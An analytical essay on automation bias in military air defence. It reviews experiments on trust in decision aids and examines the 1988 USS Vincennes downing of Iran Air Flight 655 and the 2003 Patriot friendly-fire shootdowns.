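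Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Professionals may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

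*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* describes an experiment on accountability that used a task closer to that of an air defence crew. In it, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Both aids failed often enough for a student to notice, so accountability may help less when a crew's system fails only once in a thousand tracks.

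A common proposal for reducing automation bias is to have the computer explain its recommendation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews the research on automation bias with this proposal in mind. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the findings, the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If a system has confused two tracks, the explanation "hostile because it is descending" will be as wrong as the label "hostile", and may sound more convincing.

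### How far the results apply to a missile crew

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their participants were students who had not yet served as officers. The experiment was a survey that took about 12 minutes, and its error rate could be higher or lower than the rate during a night at a missile console.

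The cadets probably followed wrong advice less often than missile operators would, because they studied each aircraft and gave an answer before seeing any advice. They therefore had a judgement of their own to defend, whereas a missile operator often sees the computer's label first. Students in Skitka's flight simulation received the instruction before they had committed to a decision, and they followed 65% of the wrong instructions, compared with 8% for the cadets and 18% for the comparable civilians. The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the order. An obvious test would be to hide the label until the operator has recorded an identification, if there is time.

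The reliability of the advice probably had a similar effect. The AI in the aircraft survey was wrong on about half the trials, and no military would keep using a system with that error rate. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, much as screeners miss more weapons when weapons are rare. A crew that has seen a thousand correct labels would find it harder to notice a wrong one than a cadet who has just seen several wrong labels.

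The survey did not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also did not include the long, quiet watches on which these errors are most likely. The best evidence on them is still the 41% omission rate among Skitka's students, who had a joystick to operate and flew for little more than an hour.

The effect of danger is harder to predict. Fear of being hit might make an operator accept a "hostile" label more readily, while fear of killing a colleague might prompt another check. The survey counted a cadet who wrongly changed "friendly" to "enemy" the same as one who did the reverse, so its combined error rate is a poor guide to how many friendly aircraft a crew would shoot down.

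A real crew also has ranks and procedures. An operator may follow a label because the rules or a superior require it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias and suggest studying it in team experiments. They also call for tests on non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Fewer than half the cadets they invited took part, and those who did may have been more careful or more interested in the subject than their classmates.

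Some of the gap between cadets and civilians could also reflect the three years between the two surveys. Chatbots came into wide use in those years, and people who have seen one make things up may be warier of any algorithm. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. Giving the test to a new group of civilians would show whether the date matters.

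When a crew has no way to check the label, as in the harder trials where one feature of the aircraft was hidden, it can only decide how far to trust the source. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, although the two kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. The cadets had adjusted their trust to what the researchers told them, and a missile crew would likewise depend on the accuracy of what its own military says about how well the system performs.

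## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. As in the laboratory experiments, the crew had access to accurate evidence, because the ship's radar was measuring the climb and several consoles could display it.

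Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), compared the ship's data tapes with testimony from its crew and the crews of two nearby US ships, the Elmer Montgomery and the Sides. The tapes recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses, but not what Captain Will Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their own consoles.

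### From take-off to launch

The Vincennes was in the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when US warships were escorting tankers. Iraq had attacked another American ship, the Stark, by mistake in May 1987. Commanders had since told captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield.

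At about 9:45 that morning, Iranian time, a gunboat fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats at 10:13. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. The table gives the airliner's distance from the Vincennes in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Time | Aircraft, from the ship's data | Events |
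|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track from Iran |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The Vincennes sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew starts calling the aircraft an F-14. One of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The Vincennes tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer suggests that it is a commercial flight |
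| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire because the ship has detected no radar emissions from the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The Sides sends the last warning on the civilian distress frequency. Aboard the Vincennes, Rogers starts to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles leave 17 seconds later and hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet |

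Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He was also directing the fight against the boats. The ship was turning hard at 30 knots to aim its remaining gun, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Rogers relied on one officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, for the air picture. Investigators later faulted Lustig for not checking the information he passed on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

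The admiral in Bahrain approved firing on the aircraft but told the ship to warn it first. He had no live data to check the report that it was an F-14, so his approval added no independent evidence.

Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The Americans sent five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. Silence on the military frequency meant almost nothing, as the fleet had explained in its briefing for arriving ships: "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft."

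Airliners were supposed to monitor the civilian frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots probably were not listening, because they were busy with the climb and had two sets of air traffic controllers to talk to. Most of the warnings addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its course and speed, so pilots had to work out whether the warning was meant for them. The last one on the civilian frequency, from the Sides, included an IFF code, but it came about a minute before the launch. The UN's aviation agency, in *Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), found that the flight crew were properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly.

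### How the errors arose

The F-14 label came largely from one IFF reading. Civilian and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, while Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for it. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout. The operator responsible for identification nevertheless reported Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty's explanation has four steps:

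1. As the aircraft took off, the operator selected its track and set a separate IFF indicator to show replies from the area of Bandar Abbas.
2. The track symbol moved with the aircraft, but the indicator kept showing replies from the original area until someone moved the setting by hand. The operator left it there for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew towards the ship.
3. A layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have received the ship's signal and replied.
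4. The indicator displayed that reply, and the operator attributed it to the aircraft he had selected.

Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had replied, so this remains a reconstruction. But the ship's main computer, which matched replies to individual tracks, never recorded Mode II from Flight 655, and a colleague who interrogated the aircraft again got only Mode III. Several of the crew also believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had reported F-14s, but the man on duty there denied it. If he was right, the crew may have mistaken one bad reading for two independent reports.

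Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the IFF error was not critical, because the crew would still have treated the track as a possible enemy without it. If he was right, the standing order about tracks from Iran mattered more than the misread code, since the order set a low firing threshold before anyone had examined the aircraft. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, undertook to correct the order.

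A second possible error concerns the track number. The Vincennes first reported the aircraft as track 4474, while the Sides reported it over the data link as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two and kept 4131. At about 10:21 a British ship, HMS Manchester, reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474. Some later writers suggest that Rogers asked about 4474 and received data on the wrong aircraft.

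The tapes partly support this. An operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds at about 10:22, when the strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although its real speed was about 380. The timing fits less well, because the computer dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after that selection and Rogers kept receiving correct altitudes until about 10:23:45, after the number had gone. Fogarty found that the data link had not confused the two tracks, but a person could still have used the old number. Nobody can settle the question because there is no record of what Rogers selected.

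The false reports that the aircraft was descending reached Rogers 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. They came mainly from a petty officer whose console should have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty suggests that the petty officer may have called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or confused the two numbers himself.

A detail in Crist's endorsement fits this explanation well. The petty officer had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate anyone would have calculated after mistaking distances of 15, 14 and 13 miles for altitudes in thousands of feet. The petty officer also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet.

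The large screens that Rogers and his advisers used made this kind of mistake hard to catch. They showed a track's position, course and speed, but could not show its altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to select it on a console, read its altitude, and compare that with an earlier reading. Rogers usually left this to operators, who he thought were better trained to do it.

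One screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air route as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the route, about 3.4 miles from its centre, but Rogers thought it was off course for an airliner.

The radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude correctly, first as 4,000 feet, then as 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Anyone who had noted these figures in order would have had a record of the climb.

### What Aegis did and did not identify

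According to Fogarty's evidence, the Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and Mode III code, but did not classify it as an airliner or a fighter. The radar operators could not even tell how large it was. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Fogarty's evidence contradicts some accounts, which say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification.

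The system automatically labelled tracks as enemies only if they were above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. People, not the computer, labelled Flight 655 "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

The misunderstanding may come from Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. One could infer from those data that the aircraft was an airliner, but not with certainty, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed civilian routes. The steady climb was better evidence, and Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

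The crew did not show algorithm aversion, because the machine had made no recommendation for them to reject. Automation bias also poorly describes most of what happened. The operator who trusted the Mode II reading without checking where it came from made something close to a commission error, but most of the others trusted their colleagues. Rogers's air-warfare adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". In the 2003 Patriot cases, by contrast, the machine itself produced the wrong identification.

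### Stress, design or an aggressive captain

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person becomes convinced that a particular event is unfolding and unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The petty officer already believed that an F-14 was attacking. He warned the others at every gap in the conversation, and was eventually shouting.

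He also thought the officer coordinating the ship's air defence was weak, and took on a leading role himself. The coordinating officer was inexperienced and had trouble with the launch procedure. While waiting for him to complete the authorisation, a missile operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times.

The testimony about altitude is weaker evidence of scenario fulfilment than it appears. Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the engagement. Fogarty matched this figure to the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it was falling into the sea. Some witnesses had probably seen the figure but misremembered when.

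The medical experts arrived after the hearings had ended, and Fogarty concluded only that stress "may have" played a major role. A simple confusion of distance and altitude could have produced the false report without unconscious distortion. Expectation explains why so few people questioned the report better than it explains the report itself.

Poor design made checking harder, but it was still possible. Crist wrote that a quick look at the console in front of Rogers's air-warfare adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. He thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles for lack of supporting evidence. A correct report at 12 miles might have made him hesitate again, although he believed that his missiles would become less effective inside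 10 miles.

Some analysts favour a third explanation, that Rogers was too aggressive, according to *Iran Air Flight 655*. Commander David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, made this criticism publicly in 1989. During the fight with the gunboats, the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters. Iran later brought a case before the International Court of Justice, arguing that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace and over Iranian waters. The two governments settled in 1996.

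Fogarty's account is more favourable to Rogers. It records that he was prepared to break off until the boats turned towards his ships, that he asked permission before firing on them, and that he let the airliner come much closer than the distance at which he had said he would shoot. Aggressiveness may explain why the Vincennes was in a gunfight when the airliner arrived, but not why a petty officer misreported its altitude.

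The best comparison is the Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same aircraft without Aegis. Its crew saw the aircraft climb and read only a Mode III code from it. Two of them judged it to be a regular Iranian passenger flight and said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember being told. Another witness described people yelling about a commercial aircraft.

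Carlson decided that the aircraft was no threat without identifying it as an airliner. Its course would not bring it close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and he had no sign of radar emissions from it. He also relied on experience of earlier flights. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west.

The evidence was therefore good enough for another crew to reach the right decision. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it. Failing to fire on a hostile aircraft would have been less dangerous for the Sides, so its crew could reasonably require stronger evidence before firing. Poor communication was the more serious failure. Rogers had tactical control of the Sides by 10:21, yet Fogarty's timeline contains no message telling him that people aboard it thought the aircraft was civilian.

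### Medals, training and TADMUS

The crew's errors also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

Fogarty nevertheless found no negligent or culpable conduct. Crist issued one administrative censure, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered him to withdraw it.

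Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) notes that some of the crew later received medals. Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain from April 1987 to May 1989. Lustig received two Navy Commendation Medals, one for his whole tour and one for his part in the fight with the gunboats. The crew received Combat Action Ribbons, which recognise service under fire. None of these awards was officially for shooting down the airliner, and the two officers' citations did not mention it.

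Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected track. He also wanted crews to practise with targets that flew like airliners. Before reaching the Gulf, the Vincennes crew had trained against 17 simulated attackers amid other air traffic, but they had told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, the encrypted military form of IFF. Mode IV cannot distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, because neither can send the American code.

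Fogarty and Crist both called for research on how stress affects crews. The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began in 1990. Its researchers studied officers in simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft and ships. They found that experienced officers often matched a contact to a familiar pattern or built a story around it, instead of comparing several possible identities.

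The researchers then designed a prototype display that plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so that a climb appeared as a rising line. It also listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat. For Flight 655, the display would have shown the climb and the Mode III code beside the reasons for suspecting an attack.

TADMUS also developed new team training, in which leaders practised giving brief, regular summaries of the situation and crew members learned to offer relevant information without being asked. After each exercise, the team discussed its mistakes with an instructor's guidance. The Navy adopted this form of debriefing for shipboard training. Such training matters as much as a better display for a crew like that of the Vincennes, because a captain busy with gunboats still needs someone to read the altitude and report it correctly.

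## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot, a missile system with a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin, to protect the invasion force from Iraqi missiles. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as missiles, killing the three airmen aboard the two aircraft. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. In both shootdowns the false identification came from the computer, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misidentified an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly.

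Investigators published far more about the Tornado than about the other two incidents, which leaves gaps in the comparison.

| | Tornado, 23 March | F-16, 24 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Unclear | Ballistic missile |
| IFF | No reply, because of a fault on the aircraft | A reply, according to one weak report | Unclear |
| Communications | Radio relay through another battery | Unclear | In contact with battalion headquarters, which shared the error |
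| Operating mode | Sources differ | Automatic, according to the same weak report | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
| Time to decide | About a minute | Unclear | Seconds |
| What the crew did | Fired | Did not fire | Made the launchers ready, and the system fired |

### The Tornado

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so a Patriot crew that sees one approaching has to assume the missile is aimed at them. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time it was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent.

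The Tornado's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's software. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

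The Board listed eight contributory factors, and none was a breach of the rules by the crew. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because the programmers had based it on the many types in use around the world. The Board thought the definition should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF was another factor. Ground crew had tested its encrypted Mode IV before the engines started, and it worked. But the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the Board rejected the idea that he had turned the equipment off. The airmen could not use the procedure for returning without IFF because they did not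 know they needed it.

The battery's Mode IV interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as another factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode I, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The battery also had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The Board considered that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

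The finding most relevant to supervision is that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a crew that hesitated over a genuine anti-radiation missile could lose its radar and perhaps be killed.

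It is less clear which mode the battery was using. The Board says the crew decided to engage and launched a missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode, and Kahn and colleagues say that a person confirmed the engagement in that mode in some of the 2003 incidents. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the Army's request. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) implies that automatic mode was already in use.

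### The F-16

On 24 March an F-16 was flying about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf when a Patriot radar locked on to it. A military spokesman said the pilot fired a missile that homed in on the radar and damaged it, without injuring any Americans (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system.

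Accounts differ on how much danger the F-16 pilot was in. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* says the battery was preparing to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortars and left the radar and launcher on automatic, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16's IFF signal. If so, the system identified the aircraft correctly without supervision.

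The pilot may also have known that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado the day before. A lock from a friendly radar had become more dangerous to ignore, so it made sense to act on weaker evidence. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as reporting that other allied crews had released radar decoys, manoeuvred hard and radioed control aircraft to make a Patriot battery break its lock.

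### The F/A-18

Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could remain in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

Early on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to the military investigation, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also detected it, and the crew there decided that their battery was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

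The agreement between the batteries and the command centre was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the batteries had the same type of radar and the same software, and the command centre was working from their data.

The officer directing the battle at the command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. When the first launcher became ready, it fired. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the soldiers had violated the procedure for obtaining launch status, but the published summary of the investigation did not explain how. White radioed that he could see two missiles. By his father's account, they hit his aircraft less than ten seconds later.

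Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been travelling with the battalion until shortly before, later interviewed people in the Army about that night. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies partly on unnamed sources, and nobody can check it against a recording because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. His sources said that the screen at the front-line battery, Echo, showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

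About 100 miles to the south, another battery, Alpha, saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown track to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch but had more time. They held fire to examine the flight data, and that pilot survived.

The sources disagree about what the radar had detected. According to the military's summary, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

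A correct IFF reply could have cleared a misclassified aircraft but not a false track, which had no transponder to reply. White's IFF equipment may therefore have worked correctly and still not saved him. Neither Hawley nor the journalists who reported on the investigation say whether it replied. Both kinds of error may have occurred that night, since Alpha's near miss seems to have involved a real aircraft that the software had reclassified.

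### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties (individual aircraft flights) in 30 days of war, during which Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives the same two figures. They work out to about 4,600 friendly flights for each missile engaged, which the Board rounds to 4,000 to one.

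That ratio is only a rough guide to what a crew saw, because many sorties never came near a Patriot radar, while others crossed several. The count of nine missiles also includes only those that threatened areas Patriot was defending, and NBC News puts the number fired at Kuwait alone at 17. Dividing by 17 still gives about 2,400 friendly flights per missile. As with the classifier in the earlier example, even a very low false-alarm rate could produce as many false alarms as there were real missiles.

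The Defense Science Board compares the mistaken shootdowns with the number of times Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft. Patriot had about 60 fire units in the region, and if each had observed every sortie, they would have made nearly 2.5 million such observations. Two mistaken shootdowns would then be a rate of less than one per million. But by Hawley's count, Patriot crews engaged only 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly. An engineer could reasonably call the system very reliable based on the first rate, but a pilot would care more about the second.

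Some crews often saw false missiles. Riggs watched them appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also encountered false tracks before the war. The Army later admitted in an internal report that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them, and that sharing the information could have reduced the problem.

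### From controllers to monitors

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode more than ten years before the invasion. He traces the problem to the mode's logic, which Patriot's engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft and radar clutter, where misidentification is much more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode.

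In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement. The results impressed the Army, although NBC News notes that congressional auditors later credited Patriot with at most four of 47 Scuds. According to Hawley, the Army then trusted automatic mode too much, while it cut training and assigned less experienced people to its crews.

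Hawley thinks automation turned the operator's job into one that people do badly. Operators who work through each engagement by hand know what is happening and stay in practice, while those who monitor an automated system have less to do and more indicators to watch, and gradually lose both the overall picture and the skill. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When the system makes a mistake, the operator has a minute or less to notice it, work out what is going on and take over.

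Training had not prepared crews for that minute. It concentrated on what the Army's investigators called "rote drills", which crews had to complete to qualify for duty. Hawley compares crews trained this way to the software, since both performed well in familiar situations and badly in unfamiliar ones.

Of the causes in this diagnosis, poor vigilance explains the two shootdowns least well. Experiments on rare targets suggest that bored crews would miss real missiles, but Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended. One could reply that the rare event was the machine's mistake, and that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado missed it. That argument works less well for the F/A-18, because Riggs had seen soldiers in the same battalion struggle for weeks to tell false tracks from real ones. His sources said that White's aircraft looked much more like a missile than any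 false track the crew had seen.

Lack of time and knowledge explains the shootdowns better than automation bias does. Under the strict definition of automation bias, the operator must have had contrary evidence and time to use it. The Patriot crew that fired on the F/A-18 could look up its speed but had only seconds to do so. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute but very little to look up, with no IFF reply and no direct link to the battalion. Hawley directs most of his criticism at the Army, and his case against it is stronger than any case against those operators. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers ready, arguing that he could have stopped the missiles in flight. Hawley called this hindsight. The Washington Post reported that Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, eventually decided against any disciplinary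 action.

### Why a second look did not save the F/A-18

Keeping the launchers on standby was a form of human approval, because they could not fire until a person acted. The person who acted did not realise that his action would launch a missile.

Drawing on this and other experience with Patriot, Hawley writes that American policy has required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years, but nobody has clearly defined it. Developers, he says, treat the requirement as met if someone is sitting at the console. He has also remarked that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he says he no longer knows what adequate training for this kind of supervision would be.

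The Defense Science Board was more optimistic than Hawley. To address Patriot's operating problems, it mainly recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The two positions overlap, because Hawley also objects that automatic mode was almost all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. But he doubts that adding an approval step will help if the operator still sees only the machine's conclusion and has seconds to judge it.

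He wants to keep automatic mode. Operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. He would allow automatic mode only if crews accept that the system can be wrong and learn from difficult cases over a long period, and if designers test how people work with the system while there is still time to change it.

### Faulty equipment as the main cause

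Another possible explanation for the deaths, which relies much less on psychology, is that the crews did what almost anyone would have done with the same information. The RAF Board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification of the Tornado as a missile and the engagement. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might also have kept the false symbol off the screen. In the F/A-18's case, the software showed a ballistic missile where there was none.

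The Defense Science Board gives this explanation some support. The first shortfall it lists is Mode IV, which "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that the Pentagon had never had enough resolve to fix it. Ted Postol, a physicist at MIT and a long-standing critic of Patriot, told Riggs that the Army's Patriot organisation had a history of failing to fix or even acknowledge problems.

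Some crews did catch the errors. Alpha held fire on the second F/A-18 despite an order to launch. The next day, Riggs's sources said, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These cases show that operators could overrule the software, though each crew had an advantage that the crew facing White's aircraft lacked. Alpha's crew was further from the supposed target and had time to check. Echo's officers had just seen the system make a fatal mistake. Their distrust was also dangerous, because if even one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, holding fire could have led to many deaths.

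The equipment explanation seems stronger for the Tornado. The Patriot crew could have saved the aircraft by waiting, but little on their screen gave them a reason to. For the F/A-18, the false track started the sequence, and a confused order led to the launch. Better knowledge of the operating mode might have been enough to prevent it. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause, and the same is true of the F/A-18.

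### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues blame the Army's organisation more than its operators, and compare it with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have similar capabilities, but Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's rules and training biased its crews towards relying on the machine, while the Navy's favoured human judgement.

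The contrast does not establish that the Navy's way of working is safer. The Vincennes had a larger crew, trained to be sceptical, but it killed 290 people, whereas the Patriot shootdowns killed three. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for human decisions did not prevent that disaster. Fogarty's evidence was that Aegis had not identified the aircraft's type, so the case shows little about what happens when a crew prefers its own identification to a correct one from the machine.

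The second Aegis case came in December 2024, the month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* describes how the cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American Super Hornet, a later version of the F/A-18. The Navy's approach therefore did not reliably protect friendly aircraft either.

Patriot's two shootdowns in 30 days can't be fairly compared with the two by Aegis ships in 36 years without knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crews expected an attack. Nobody in this debate supplies those numbers. The tasks also differ, since a crew defending troops from ballistic missiles often has less time than one watching an aircraft approach a ship. If the Army had copied the Navy's procedure without changing anything else, its crews might have shot down fewer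 friendly aircraft and missed some of the nine missiles.

### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that waiting for permission is often impractical against ballistic missiles. Patriot units did not fire again in that war, and luckily there were no more missiles for them to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

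By December 2004 the U.S. Army had started to give battalion command posts satellite radios for exchanging voice and data with the headquarters that identified aircraft and authorised engagements. It had also revised its procedures and changed the software that identifies and classifies objects and matches tracks from different radars. Trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question the system's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

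The commander who reviewed the RAF Board's findings recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to give a cockpit warning of any IFF failure. Neither measure depended on a Patriot crew's judgement. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

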